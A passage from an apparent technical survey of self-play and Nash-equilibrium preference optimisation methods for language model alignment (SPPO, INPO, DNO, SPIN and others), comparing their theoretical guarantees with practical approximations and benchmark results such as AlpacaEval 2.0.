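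Nash Prox with c = 0.3 and α = 10β reached lower average exploitability over 25 random seeds than online IPO, Nash-MD, EGPO and online DPO (the DPO loss with fresh responses from the current model). Online DPO diverged, which Tiapkin and colleagues attribute to the method not being designed to solve the game. EGPO's look-ahead step guarantees steady progress when the policy is a probability table, but it was not enough to stabilise the neural network.

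Exploitability rose and fell during training for every baseline. Tiapkin and colleagues see this as direct evidence that the final policy needs the condition on β to converge. The evidence is weaker than that, because exploitability can rise temporarily even in a run that converges. In the game between A, B and C with β = 0.01, small SPG steps near the equilibrium always bring the scores closer to their equilibrium values, but from some directions they temporarily increase exploitability. The curves do show that it is risky to stop training a baseline at an arbitrary moment.

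The tests by Zhou and colleagues separate the effect of sampling from that of the network. They ran tabular policies with exact gradients in random games with ten responses, at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. EGPO with uniform sampling converged exponentially, but SPG, which is online IPO with pairs sampled from the current policy, did not. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which requires β above 2 for ten responses. It is consistent with the factor π(y) in the SPG update, which slows learning about rare responses. A policy-gradient version of Nash-MD converged only at large β, while the version with uniform sampling converged to a point short of the equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to avoiding nested optimisation, but the two versions also sampled responses differently.

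Chen and colleagues tested optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) with neural policies on games with 100 responses. They built most of the preference matrices to have an equilibrium that uses every response, as their theorem requires. OMWU reached a lower duality gap than the other methods, though its gap was noisy. Methods with a fixed penalty of β = 0.001 levelled off at a gap that depended on β. The three nested methods, MPO, ONPO and SPPO (a multiplicative-weights method described in the next section), failed to converge despite an extensive search over settings. Each used 10 gradient steps per inner problem and took 3 to 10 times as long to run as OMWU, EGPO or mirror descent.

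Chen and colleagues suggest that 10 inner steps may have been too few, but they ruled out using more because of the running time, so the cause remains uncertain. The comparison also favours OMWU because the games suit its theorem and its loss draws pairs uniformly from the 100 responses, which is impossible with text. The games have no prompts, so the network never has to share what it learns between them. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test on a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues trained one with Nash Prox, and a later section covers its win rates.

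## Training losses that approximate the self-play update

SPG changes the policy after every small batch of judgments. Three widely used alternatives, SPPO, INPO and DNO, work in a few long rounds. In each round the current model answers thousands of prompts, a judge compares the answers, and the model trains on the results to approximate the next policy that the exact self-play update would give. For SPPO and DNO that update is multiplicative weights, under which every response y satisfies

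log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

A language model gives the log-probability of any response, so the left-hand side is easy to compute. The right-hand side is out of reach for text, because the win rate is an average over all possible opposing responses and the normaliser Z_t is a sum over all possible responses. The three methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing these two quantities. (The papers on INPO and DNO write η for the inverse of the step size. Here η is the step size throughout.)

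### SPPO: a fixed value for the normaliser

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced, fits the equation by least squares. Its ideal loss is the average, over responses y from π_t, of

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η P(y ≻ π_t) + log Z_t]².

If the network can bring this loss to zero in every round, an assumption called realisability, training reproduces multiplicative weights. Under this assumption, Theorem 4.1 shows that a step size of order 1/√T gives the average policy a duality gap of order 1/√T.

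The loss that Wu and colleagues actually train with is

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y) − ½)]².

P̂(y) is the response's average win probability against five responses sampled from the current model, as judged by PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. The constant η/2 replaces log Z_t.

Replacing log Z_t with the constant η/2 causes little error when η is small. The regret proof showed that log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so at η = 0.04 the error is at most 0.0002. But SPPO's experiments used η = 1000. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues work out log Z_t for two extreme cases. If every pairwise preference is 50–50, it approaches η/2. If raters rank all responses strictly, it approaches log((e^η − 1)/η), which is about 993 at η = 1000, while η/2 is 500. Under a strict ranking, the exact update raises the probability of only the top 0.7% of responses. Using 500 instead gives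 the whole upper half positive targets, which no policy can meet because the probabilities would sum to far more than one.

A step size of 1000 is also much larger than the theorem assumes. If one response's win rate is 0.01 higher than another's, the exact update multiplies its odds against the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the updated policy is close to a best reply to the current one. The bound on the average policy's exploitability contains the term η/8, which is 125 here. Exploitability can never exceed one half, so the bound is uninformative. In practice, the optimiser keeps the step small because each round makes one pass through about 20,000 prompts at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and stops long before the log-ratios reach their targets. The effective step therefore depends on when training stops, which the theorem doesn't cover.

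### One update from five responses

Sampling error matters even when the judge gives every pairwise probability exactly. For example, in the game between A, B and C with a uniform current policy and η = 5, the five sampled responses could be A, B, C, C and C.

| | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate against the current policy | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 | |
| Win rate against the five samples | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.480 | |
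| Current policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| Next policy, exact update | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.055 |
| Next policy, all five samples | 0.307 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.097 |
| Next policy, best and worst sample only | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.302 | 0.105 |

B looks best because it beats C, which is overrepresented in the sample. The fifth row uses the estimated win rates of all three responses and rescales the result to sum to one. The last row follows SPPO in training only on the responses with the highest and lowest scores, here B and C. Both meet their targets, and A gets the remaining probability. A loses a quarter of its probability when it should have gained the most, and the new policy is easier to beat than the old one.

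A response other than A ranks highest in about a third of all samples of five from the uniform policy, so this sample is not unusual.

Squared loss fits the average target, so a network that sees many similar prompts can average out much of this noise, but two distortions remain. First, SPPO counts each response's comparison with itself as a tie. On average, this shrinks the gap between the response's estimated win rate and one half by a fifth, which has the same effect as taking a smaller step. Second, choosing the best and worst of five responses favours those whose win rates are overestimated or underestimated, respectively, and training on more prompts does not remove this bias.

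### INPO: cancelling the normaliser

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* needs neither win-rate estimates nor a value for the normaliser. Its exact update is mirror descent on the regularised game. Subtracting that update's formula for log π_{t+1}(y') from the one for log π_{t+1}(y) removes the normaliser. Write

h(π; y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − ηβ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − ηβ) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y')).

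The next policy is the only one for which h equals η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)] for every pair. INPO then replaces this difference in win rates with a constant. It samples two responses from π_t, asks the judge which is better, and minimises the average of

[h(π; winner, loser) − η/2]².

The A, B and C game shows how this loss can lead to the right policy even though the winner's target is always η/2. With a uniform policy again, η = 5 and no reference penalty, the exact update raises the log-odds of A against C by 0.5. But raters prefer C to A 60% of the time, so comparisons of A and C have an average target of −0.5 for A, which is the wrong direction. Comparisons of A and B have an average target of 1.5 for A, and those of B and C have one of 1.0 for B. No policy can match all three averages. The least-squares fit raises the log-odds of A against both B and C by exactly 0.5, the same as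 the exact update.

Proposition 6 of the INPO paper proves in general that the loss with judged pairs and the loss with exact win rates differ only by a constant that does not depend on π. Each response in a pair serves as a randomly drawn opponent for the other, so the proof requires both to be independent samples from π_t. The equivalence does not hold when training uses the best and worst of several samples.

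The simpler loss is noisier, because a single comparison of A and C has a target of 2.5 or −2.5, five times the size of the true change.

INPO's convergence theorems concern the exact updates. They assume that |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| is at most some B for every policy the algorithm might produce. With shrinking steps, the final policy then satisfies

KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 32 max(Bβ, 1)²/(β²(T + 1)).

For exact updates that start at the reference, the penalty keeps every log-ratio within 1/β, so the maximum in the bound is one. At β = 0.1, this bound guarantees a KL distance of 0.01 after 320,000 rounds, while the earlier result for mirror descent with a fixed step guarantees it after about 160. The limit on log-ratios does not apply to a network that fits the updates imperfectly, and the theorem does not cover how fitting errors add up over rounds.

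Comparing pairs has another drawback, which Wu and colleagues give as a reason for SPPO's design. A loss on differences depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, not on their levels. If the target difference is 1, the model fits it exactly when the winner's log-probability falls by 2 and the loser's falls by 3. Both responses become rarer, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. SPPO penalises this outcome because it has a separate target for each response. For a tabular policy with enough data, the two designs give the same result, because comparisons cover every response and the probabilities must sum to one. With two training responses per prompt, they can behave very differently.

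### DNO: cross-entropy on preference differences

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, also cancels the normaliser by comparing pairs, but it starts from plain multiplicative weights and uses a classification loss. For responses y and y', define

- the target, z = σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t));
- the prediction, ẑ = σ((1/η)[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))]).

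DNO minimises the cross-entropy −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ), which is lowest when ẑ equals the target z. Only the exact update makes them equal for every pair. The target can differ from the probability that raters prefer y to y'. Against the uniform policy, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's, so the target for this pair is σ(0.1) = 0.525, even though raters prefer A to B 80% of the time.

Unlike INPO's loss, this one has the right solution whatever policies supply the pairs, as long as the learner knows the win rates against π_t. The choice of sampler affects only how much data the fit requires. Theorem 1 bounds that error within a single round. With N pairs and probability at least 1 − δ, the squared total variation distance between the fitted policy and the exact update, averaged over prompts, is at most of order

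C R² log(M/δ)/N.

The total variation distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two policies. The bound rests on three conditions:

- Realisability: the set of M candidate policies contains the exact update from any policy that training might reach.
- Bounded log-ratios: no candidate changes a response's log-probability by more than R in one round.
- Concentrability: C, which measures how much larger the fitted policy's squared errors are on responses it would actually give than on the sampled pairs, is finite. The bound is useful only if C is small.

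If C = 1, R = 10, δ = 0.05 and there are a million policies, a typical error of 0.01 requires about 17 million pairs in every round, ignoring the unstated constant. The practical version of DNO built about 61,000 new pairs in its first round, for which the same formula gives a typical error of 0.17.

Rosset and colleagues expect these errors to add to the usual bound for the average policy, but they do not prove a combined theorem. They do show that each exact update improves on the last policy:

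P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

When preferences are cyclic, a policy can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older policy. In the multiplicative weights run shown earlier, every policy beats the one before it, but the round 17 policy wins only 42% of the time against the round 5 policy.

### The practical version of DNO

The theoretical loss requires accurate win rates, which take a lot of computation to estimate. Rosset and colleagues therefore trained with a simplified version, DNO-Prct. They started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, one for each round. Each round has five steps.

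1. The current model, or student, writes five responses to each prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, the teacher, supplies a sixth.
2. GPT-4-Turbo sees all six side by side and rates each on a six-point scale for qualities such as correctness and conciseness.
3. Responses rated 5 or 6 can serve as winners. Each forms a pair with every response rated at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner is the student's.
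4. Old pairs join the new ones. Their number is at most 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that.
5. The student trains for at most one pass with the DPO loss, −log σ(b[log(π(y⁺)/π_t(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_t(y⁻))]), where y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ the loser and b is 0.1 or 0.05.

The algorithm returns whichever round's model does best on validation data.

Including the teacher's answers gives the student examples better than its own, and rating them allows the student's answer to be preferred when it scores higher. In the first round, the teacher's answer was preferred in 30,700 of the new pairs and the student's in 4,200. By the third, the teacher's was preferred in 7,100 and the student's in 32,400. These counts somewhat overstate the student's progress, because five student responses are compared with one from the teacher and the student needs a smaller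 margin to win.

The loss in step 5 is DNO's cross-entropy with a target of one. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the true target cannot exceed σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify replacing it with one by rescaling. Multiplying both the win rates and the coefficient 1/η by a constant c leaves the exact update unchanged but moves the targets towards 0 or 1. For a win-rate gap of 0.1, c = 50 brings the target to 0.993. A wider gap needs a smaller c, which is why the method keeps only pairs with a large margin.

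The rescaled coefficient is b = c/η, so b and c together determine the step size η. Even with win rates of 1 and 0, the widest possible gap, the target reaches 0.993 only at c = 5. With b = 0.1, that means a step size of 50, and narrower gaps in win rate require even larger steps to reach the same target. The original cross-entropy is minimized at the right log-ratio, but with a target of exactly one, the loss keeps falling as the gap in log-probability grows, so the step size again depends on when training stops.

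### Where practice leaves the theorem

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, mostly with GPT-4o as teacher and rater. They state that DNO-Prct does not inherit DNO's guarantees. The table includes the departures from DNO that they list and two more that follow from the algorithm's design, the replayed pairs and the single pass of training.

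| What the theory assumes | What DNO-Prct does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Targets computed from win rates, at most 0.73 | Sets every target to one | No finite best policy for the loss |
| Known win rates against the current policy | Uses ratings on a short scale | A gap of two points has no fixed meaning as a win-rate gap |
| Accurate judgments | Rates all responses in one query, with the teacher's always last in Tsai and colleagues' version | Missing or misnumbered scores, and any position bias falls on the teacher |
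| Enough pairs to cover the responses that matter | Draws five responses per prompt at the start of the round | Poor coverage, and samples that grow out of date as the policy moves |
| Targets recomputed for each new policy | Replays old pairs with their old labels | Old judgments count more than once |
| An exact fit, or a fit with bounded error | Trains a network for one pass | Unknown error in every round |
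| A uniform mixture of all rounds' policies | Releases one checkpoint | No guarantee for the released model |

Unlike multiplicative weights, replay counts earlier payoffs more than once. The current policy already contains every earlier payoff at full weight, and each round measures log-ratios from that policy, so a replayed pair starts with a gap of zero and pushes the model in the same direction again. Tsai and colleagues suggest that replay helps by stopping the model from returning to behaviour that earlier rounds penalised. This practical argument may well be right, but it has no counterpart in the theorem.

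The margin filter also poorly predicts the size of an update. Tsai and colleagues point out that every pair has the same gradient weight at the start of a round, whether the ratings differ by two points or by five. The filter mainly changes the data. In their tests, raising the minimum margin from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and lowered the average rating of the losing responses from 3.70 to 0.92.

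Replacing win rates with ratings may be the most serious departure, because it can remove the game. A response's win rate depends on its opponent. In the cyclic example, B recovers because its payoff rises once C becomes common. If ratings do not change with the policy, each round makes the highest-rated responses more likely, and DNO-Prct becomes repeated reward maximisation.

The rater sees all six responses together, so each rating may depend partly on the other five. In both studies the teacher's average rating fell over the rounds, from 4.99 to 4.59 in the original and from 4.86 to 4.26 for Llama in the re-implementation, although the teacher's responses were written in advance. But each round used different prompts, and Tsai and colleagues could not separate the effect of harder prompts from that of stronger competing responses. They did not test cyclic preferences.

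The mixture and the number of rounds would be a problem even if all the other approximations were exact. After three rounds, the best general bound on the average policy's exploitability is √(D/6) against rivals at KL distance D from the starting model. Exploitability can't exceed one half, so the bound is informative only when D is less than 1.5. That includes, for example, a rival that samples only from a group of responses that the starting model already gives at least 22% of the time. A three-round run took Tsai and colleagues 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. At that pace, it would take about two years to run the 1,400 rounds needed for an exploitability of 0.05 against a rival whose group has a total probability of 1/1,000 under the starting model.

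Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that deploying the mixture is unrealistic, so they rely on steady improvement and validation data to choose one model. Validation can find a good checkpoint but does not measure exploitability. They also describe a version with a reference penalty that plays Nash-MD's mixture and aims at last-iterate convergence, which would remove the need for an average, but their experiments used the version without the penalty.

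### Confident judgments between near-identical responses

SPPO treats the judge's estimated win rates as exact targets, so an overconfident judge leads to oversized updates. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared PairRM's margins with the semantic similarity of the responses, measured as the cosine between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). PairRM often gave one response an extreme probability of winning, even for pairs with a similarity above 0.9.

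Suppose two responses differ in one word and have estimated win rates of 0.9 and 0.1. At η = 1000, SPPO's loss has targets of +400 and −400 for their log-ratios. The responses share almost all their tokens, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the other's too. To separate them, training has to exploit whatever distinguishes that one word, and the gradient stays large because the log-ratios are so far from their targets. If the judge's preference was noise, the model learns a strong habit that has no basis. Chen and colleagues argue that such pairs come to dominate the training signal, increase the variance of the gradients and make the policy worse in later rounds. They have direct evidence that the judge is overconfident, but they infer from the form of the gradient that this causes the decline. Their explanation fits the decline but does not rule out other causes.

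Their correction, semantic-calibrated SPPO (S-SPPO), shrinks the estimated win rate towards one half:

P̂_c(y) = ½ + (1 − S)(P̂(y) − ½),

where S is the average similarity between y and the other sampled responses, with negative values set to zero. In practice S is just the similarity between the chosen winner and loser. At S = 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and the target falls from 400 to 20. S-SPPO also adds a term to the loss that pushes apart the network's internal representations of the two responses. Without it, Chen and colleagues expect that so many weakened targets could leave the model unable to tell similar responses apart.

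Shrinking each pairwise preference this way keeps the game symmetric and constant-sum, because similarity is the same in both directions and the calibrated probabilities that y beats y' and that y' beats y still sum to one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the average policy's duality gap still falls as 1/√T, and that a representation term of weight λ and size at most M adds at most 2λM to exploitability.

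The proof shrinks each pairwise margin by that pair's similarity, while the formula above shrinks a response's average margin by its average similarity. The results can differ a lot. Suppose a response ties with three near-copies of similarity 0.9 and beats one quite different response by a margin of 0.4. Shrinking pair by pair leaves its average margin at 0.1, while the formula cuts it to about 0.03.

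The guarantee also applies only to the calibrated game, whose equilibrium policy may lose to another policy in the original game. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9 and C resembles neither, the calibrated margin of A over B is 0.03 instead of 0.3, and the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C move from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to about (0.61, 0.30, 0.09). This is an improvement if raters can't really tell A from B, but if they can, a rival that always answers A beats the new policy 58% of the time. Arithmetic is one case where similarity can mislead, because a correct solution and one with a single wrong digit have nearly identical embeddings.

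### SPIN: self-play towards demonstrations

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) has a similar name and almost the same loss, but it solves a different problem. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts with demonstrations, which are prompts with answers written by people. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts. No rater compares the two answers, because the logistic loss used to train the next model always treats the demonstration as the winner and the current model's answer as the loser.

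Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player tries to distinguish human answers from the model's and the other tries to make them indistinguishable. They prove that training reaches its global optimum only when the model's distribution of answers equals that of the demonstrations. At that point, the effects of the demonstrations (winners) and the model's answers (losers) on the gradient cancel on average. Before then, the model's own answers contribute nothing on average to the first gradient step of a round, because ∇log π averages to zero over a policy's own samples. That step therefore has the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

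SPIN's target does not depend on preferences. If every demonstration in the game between A, B and C is B, the target is a model that always answers B, even though a model that always answers A would beat it 80% of the time. SPIN also labels the student's answer as the loser even when it is better than the demonstration, whereas DNO-Prct uses the rater's judgment to decide which answer wins.

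## What experiments with language models show, and what they cannot measure

Researchers have fine-tuned language models with most of these methods, and the tuned models usually beat the ones they started from. How close they come to an equilibrium is unknown, because exploitability depends on the strongest possible rival, and researchers compare each model with only a few rivals they chose.

### Win rates against chosen rivals

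In the game between A, B and C, a developer could test a model that always answers A against one that always answers B and report an 80% win rate, even though C would beat the model 60% of the time. Winning against any number of chosen rivals puts no upper limit on exploitability. Losses are more informative because they set a minimum. If one rival wins 59% of the time, exploitability is at least 0.09.

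The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a small duality gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. Zhou et al. and Tiapkin et al. computed this gap, or the exploitability, only in small synthetic games, and reported win rates for their language models.

A rival trained to beat the finished model would give a better lower bound. Because its opponent is frozen, training it is ordinary reward maximisation, with the win rate as the reward. There appears to be no published experiment that does this to a preference-tuned language model, although several come close:

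- In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), an adversary learns to write prompts that the defending model answers badly. It does not offer competing answers.
- *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains policies to find pairs of responses that the judge gets wrong, so its target is the judge and not the tuned model.
- *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) adds an adversary that alters the preference probabilities within a budget. The fine-tuned models become more robust to such changes, but the adversary is again changing the judge.
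- The explorer policies of Nan and colleagues look for informative opponents, but their purpose is to collect training data.

A trained rival can also be much weaker than the strongest one. Munos and colleagues trained one model as a best reply to the supervised model, and it won 94.3% of the time against that model. Their RLHF model, which was not trained against the supervised model, beat it 99.0% of the time. The KL penalty may have limited the best reply, or the preference model used in training may have already predicted that it would win.

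Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues, who trained no model but wrote a single adversarial answer and submitted it for every prompt of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The answer had a win rate of 86.5% after adjustment for length. A policy that ignores the prompt can therefore do very well in the game that this judge defines. Ordinary comparisons between tuned models would not reveal such a policy, because none of those models gives that answer.

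### The first experiment: summarisation

Munos and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2023, on summarizing online posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used Nash-MD, which trains the current model against a mixture of itself and the reference model, and tried several mixing weights, where 0 is pure self-play. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, judged the summaries. The table gives the win rates of five mixtures and of self-play.

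| Weight on the reference | Against self-play | Against RLHF | Against the best reply to the supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 50.0% | 48.9% | 78.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 80.4% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 83.9% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% | 79.0% |

Munos and colleagues conclude that weights from 0.125 to 0.375 work best, but the advantage over self-play almost disappears at 0.25 and returns at 0.375. This suggests that some of the advantage comes from chance differences between training runs.

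*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, still cites the 59.8% win rate over RLHF. But RLHF learned from a reward model and the other methods from a preference model, so the result depends on how good each model was. Munos and colleagues also used the same settings for all the game-based methods without tuning them, and they say the experiments were not meant to show that either approach is better.

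The full comparison of 14 models contains a cycle. RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one of the averaged networks 51.2% of the time, and that network beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. Noise could easily produce margins this small. The model with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others, so the cycle did not affect which model came first.

### Two later head-to-head studies

Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. Another Gemma-2-2B model, which they trained on public preference data, supplied the preferences during training and also judged the results. They trained with each method for ten epochs and kept the two checkpoints that did best against the reference model.

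| Method | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77–77% | |
| Nash-MD | 73–73% | 53–56% |
| Mirror descent | 72–73% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 70–72% | 51–53% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55–55% | 74–74% |

EGPO, the look-ahead method, ranked first, but its lead over MPO is small. The two versions of Nash-MD differ by about 18 points, four times the gap between EGPO and the better version, so implementation can matter more than the choice of method. The same judge also picked the best checkpoints and scored the final comparison, which favours methods whose results vary a lot between checkpoints.

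In these results, MPO does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beats Nash-MD directly, 51% to 54% of the time. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign of non-transitive preferences, but there is no cycle, because both models beat the reference and the six methods tested can be ranked so that each beats all those below it.

An exact Bradley–Terry judge could produce the same pattern. Suppose the reference's responses always score 0, model 1's always score 1, and model 2's score 5 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise. Model 1 beats the reference 73.1% of the time and model 2 beats it 71.5% of the time, yet model 2 beats model 1 52.9% of the time.

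Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on a public prompt collection using a 2-billion-parameter judge, then used a different judge, Gemma-3-27B, to compare answers to held-out prompts. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the supervised model, 53.4% against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO. The 99.9% confidence intervals for the last two figures are ±1.7 percentage points.

Nash Prox's win over online IPO is evidence that its extra penalty for moving away from the target network helps. The result does not show whether the penalty brings the model closer to equilibrium or just makes training steadier. Online DPO also beat online IPO, 52.8% of the time, although online IPO has a convergence theorem for the game and online DPO diverged in the same paper's synthetic games. Success in small games did not predict how these two methods ranked on text.

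### AlpacaEval 2.0

Most other experiments use AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. Its length-controlled score uses regression to estimate the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The table combines two sets of experiments, each of which ran several methods for three rounds. The first seven rows come from Chen and colleagues, who developed S-SPPO and took some SPPO scores from the original SPPO paper. The last five come from the INPO experiments.

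| Starting model | Training judge | Method | Score before | Score after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | Iterative IPO | 17.1% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | Iterative DPO | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | Snorkel's iterative DPO | not applicable | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | SPPO | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | S-SPPO | 17.1% | 30.8% |
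| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | SPPO | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | S-SPPO | 22.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised Llama-3-8B | Reward model | Iterative DPO | 16.0% | 28.3% |
| Supervised Llama-3-8B | Reward model | INPO | 16.0% | 37.6% |
| Supervised Llama-3-8B | Preference model | Iterative DPO | 16.0% | 28.5% |
| Supervised Llama-3-8B | Preference model | SPPO | 16.0% | 32.8% |
| Supervised Llama-3-8B | Preference model | INPO | 16.0% | 42.6% |

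Chen and colleagues' own DPO and IPO runs are the closest to a controlled comparison of losses, because they kept SPPO's prompts, sampling and judge and changed only the loss. After one round, all three methods were within about a point. SPPO then kept improving, while DPO peaked at 24.2% in the second round and IPO declined from the start. Snorkel's separately trained DPO model did better than either run, so part of SPPO's advantage may come from how well each baseline was set up.

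The two groups of experiments rank the SPPO and IPO losses in opposite orders. Iterative IPO has the same loss as INPO without its reference penalty if the current model serves as the reference in each round. Iterative IPO finished 8 points behind SPPO in the first group, but INPO without the penalty scored 41.6% in the second, nearly 9 points ahead of SPPO. The starting models, judges and settings all differed, and any of them could have reversed the order. Theory does not explain the reversal, because the exact theoretical update is the same for both losses.

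INPO's results with a reward model help to separate the effect of the training procedure from that of general preferences. INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points with the reward model as judge, compared with 14.1 points with the preference model. Most of its advantage therefore remains with a reward model, whose preferences contain no cycles. The rest could come from preferences that a reward model cannot represent, or from the preference model being a more accurate judge, since earlier studies had found it to be better on RewardBench, a test of judges.

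*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports a similar benefit from a general preference model. SPPO trained with this model had higher raw win rates than SPPO trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Raw win rates do not correct for response length, and the comparison also does not show whether the gain came from the model's ability to represent cyclic preferences or from its accuracy.

### How much comes from fresh data

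In every round of the iterative methods, new answers from the current model are judged, and this alone could improve a model. Iterative DPO also does this, but it is not designed to find the equilibrium of a general preference game. On Mistral, its best round achieved about 60% of SPPO's gain, and in the INPO experiments it achieved a little under half of INPO's gain.

Tsai and colleagues cite two studies that support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues found that sampling from the current policy was the deciding factor in online training's advantage over offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the sampler only every few steps worked about as well as fully online training, and much better than offline training.

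However, a method can score high without fresh samples. Tsai and colleagues also cite SimPO, an offline method that does not use a game, which reached 44.7% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, higher than any score in the table. SimPO used different training data, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better algorithm, but it does mean high AlpacaEval scores are weak evidence for equilibrium seeking.

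Researchers have done fewer comparisons with reward-based reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared MPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and with iterative DPO. They started all the methods from the same supervised model and trained the reward model on the same comparisons as MPO's preference model. MPO scored higher than the other methods on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult benchmark questions, but its scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others over four rounds of self-play.

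This design controls for the data but not for the model that judges responses. A stricter test would use one preference model for both methods and have PPO maximise the win rate against a fixed opponent. The methods would then differ only in whether the opponent changes during training, as it does in self-play.

### Small differences and different judges

Gains on one benchmark often fail to appear on another. Between the first and third rounds, SPPO's AlpacaEval score with Llama rose from 31.7% to 38.8%, while its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, fell from 31.0% to 29.8%. Chen and colleagues call this drop a severe collapse and count it as evidence that SPPO is unstable. But with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain both the drop and S-SPPO's rise from 30.0% to 31.5%.

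The INPO experiments also included six academic benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. On average, INPO scored 60.0, SPPO 59.5, iterative DPO 58.8 and the supervised model 55.5. INPO therefore led iterative DPO by 1.2 points on these benchmarks, compared with 14 points on AlpacaEval. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, INPO scored slightly below the supervised model.

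The choice of AlpacaEval judge can affect scores more than the choice of method. When Chen and colleagues re-evaluated SPPO's released Llama model with a different version of the judge, its score rose from 38.8% to 44.8%. S-SPPO's lead over SPPO was less than 3 points with either judge.

### DNO and its stronger teacher

The most detailed ablations come from Tsai and colleagues, who re-implemented DNO-Prct, ran the experiments in 2024 and published them in November 2026. They used 63,967 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with GPT-4o as teacher and rater. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. The tuned Llama model outscored Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4%.

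They then trained Llama with parts of the method changed or removed. Each row below is a single run.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, five student answers per prompt | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| One student answer per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
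| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Supervised start, with old pairs replayed | 44.9% | 45.1% | 4,342 |
| Supervised start, without replay | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The second and third rows show that little of the gain depends on self-play. With one student answer per prompt, every new pair compares the student's answer with one from GPT-4o, and this version scored as well as the full method. Without teacher answers, the student's answers are compared only with each other, as in the theory, and this version scored the same as offline DPO, which trained on a fixed dataset. But the raw win rates of these versions differ by only about two points, so the apparent benefit of the teacher depends heavily on the length adjustment.

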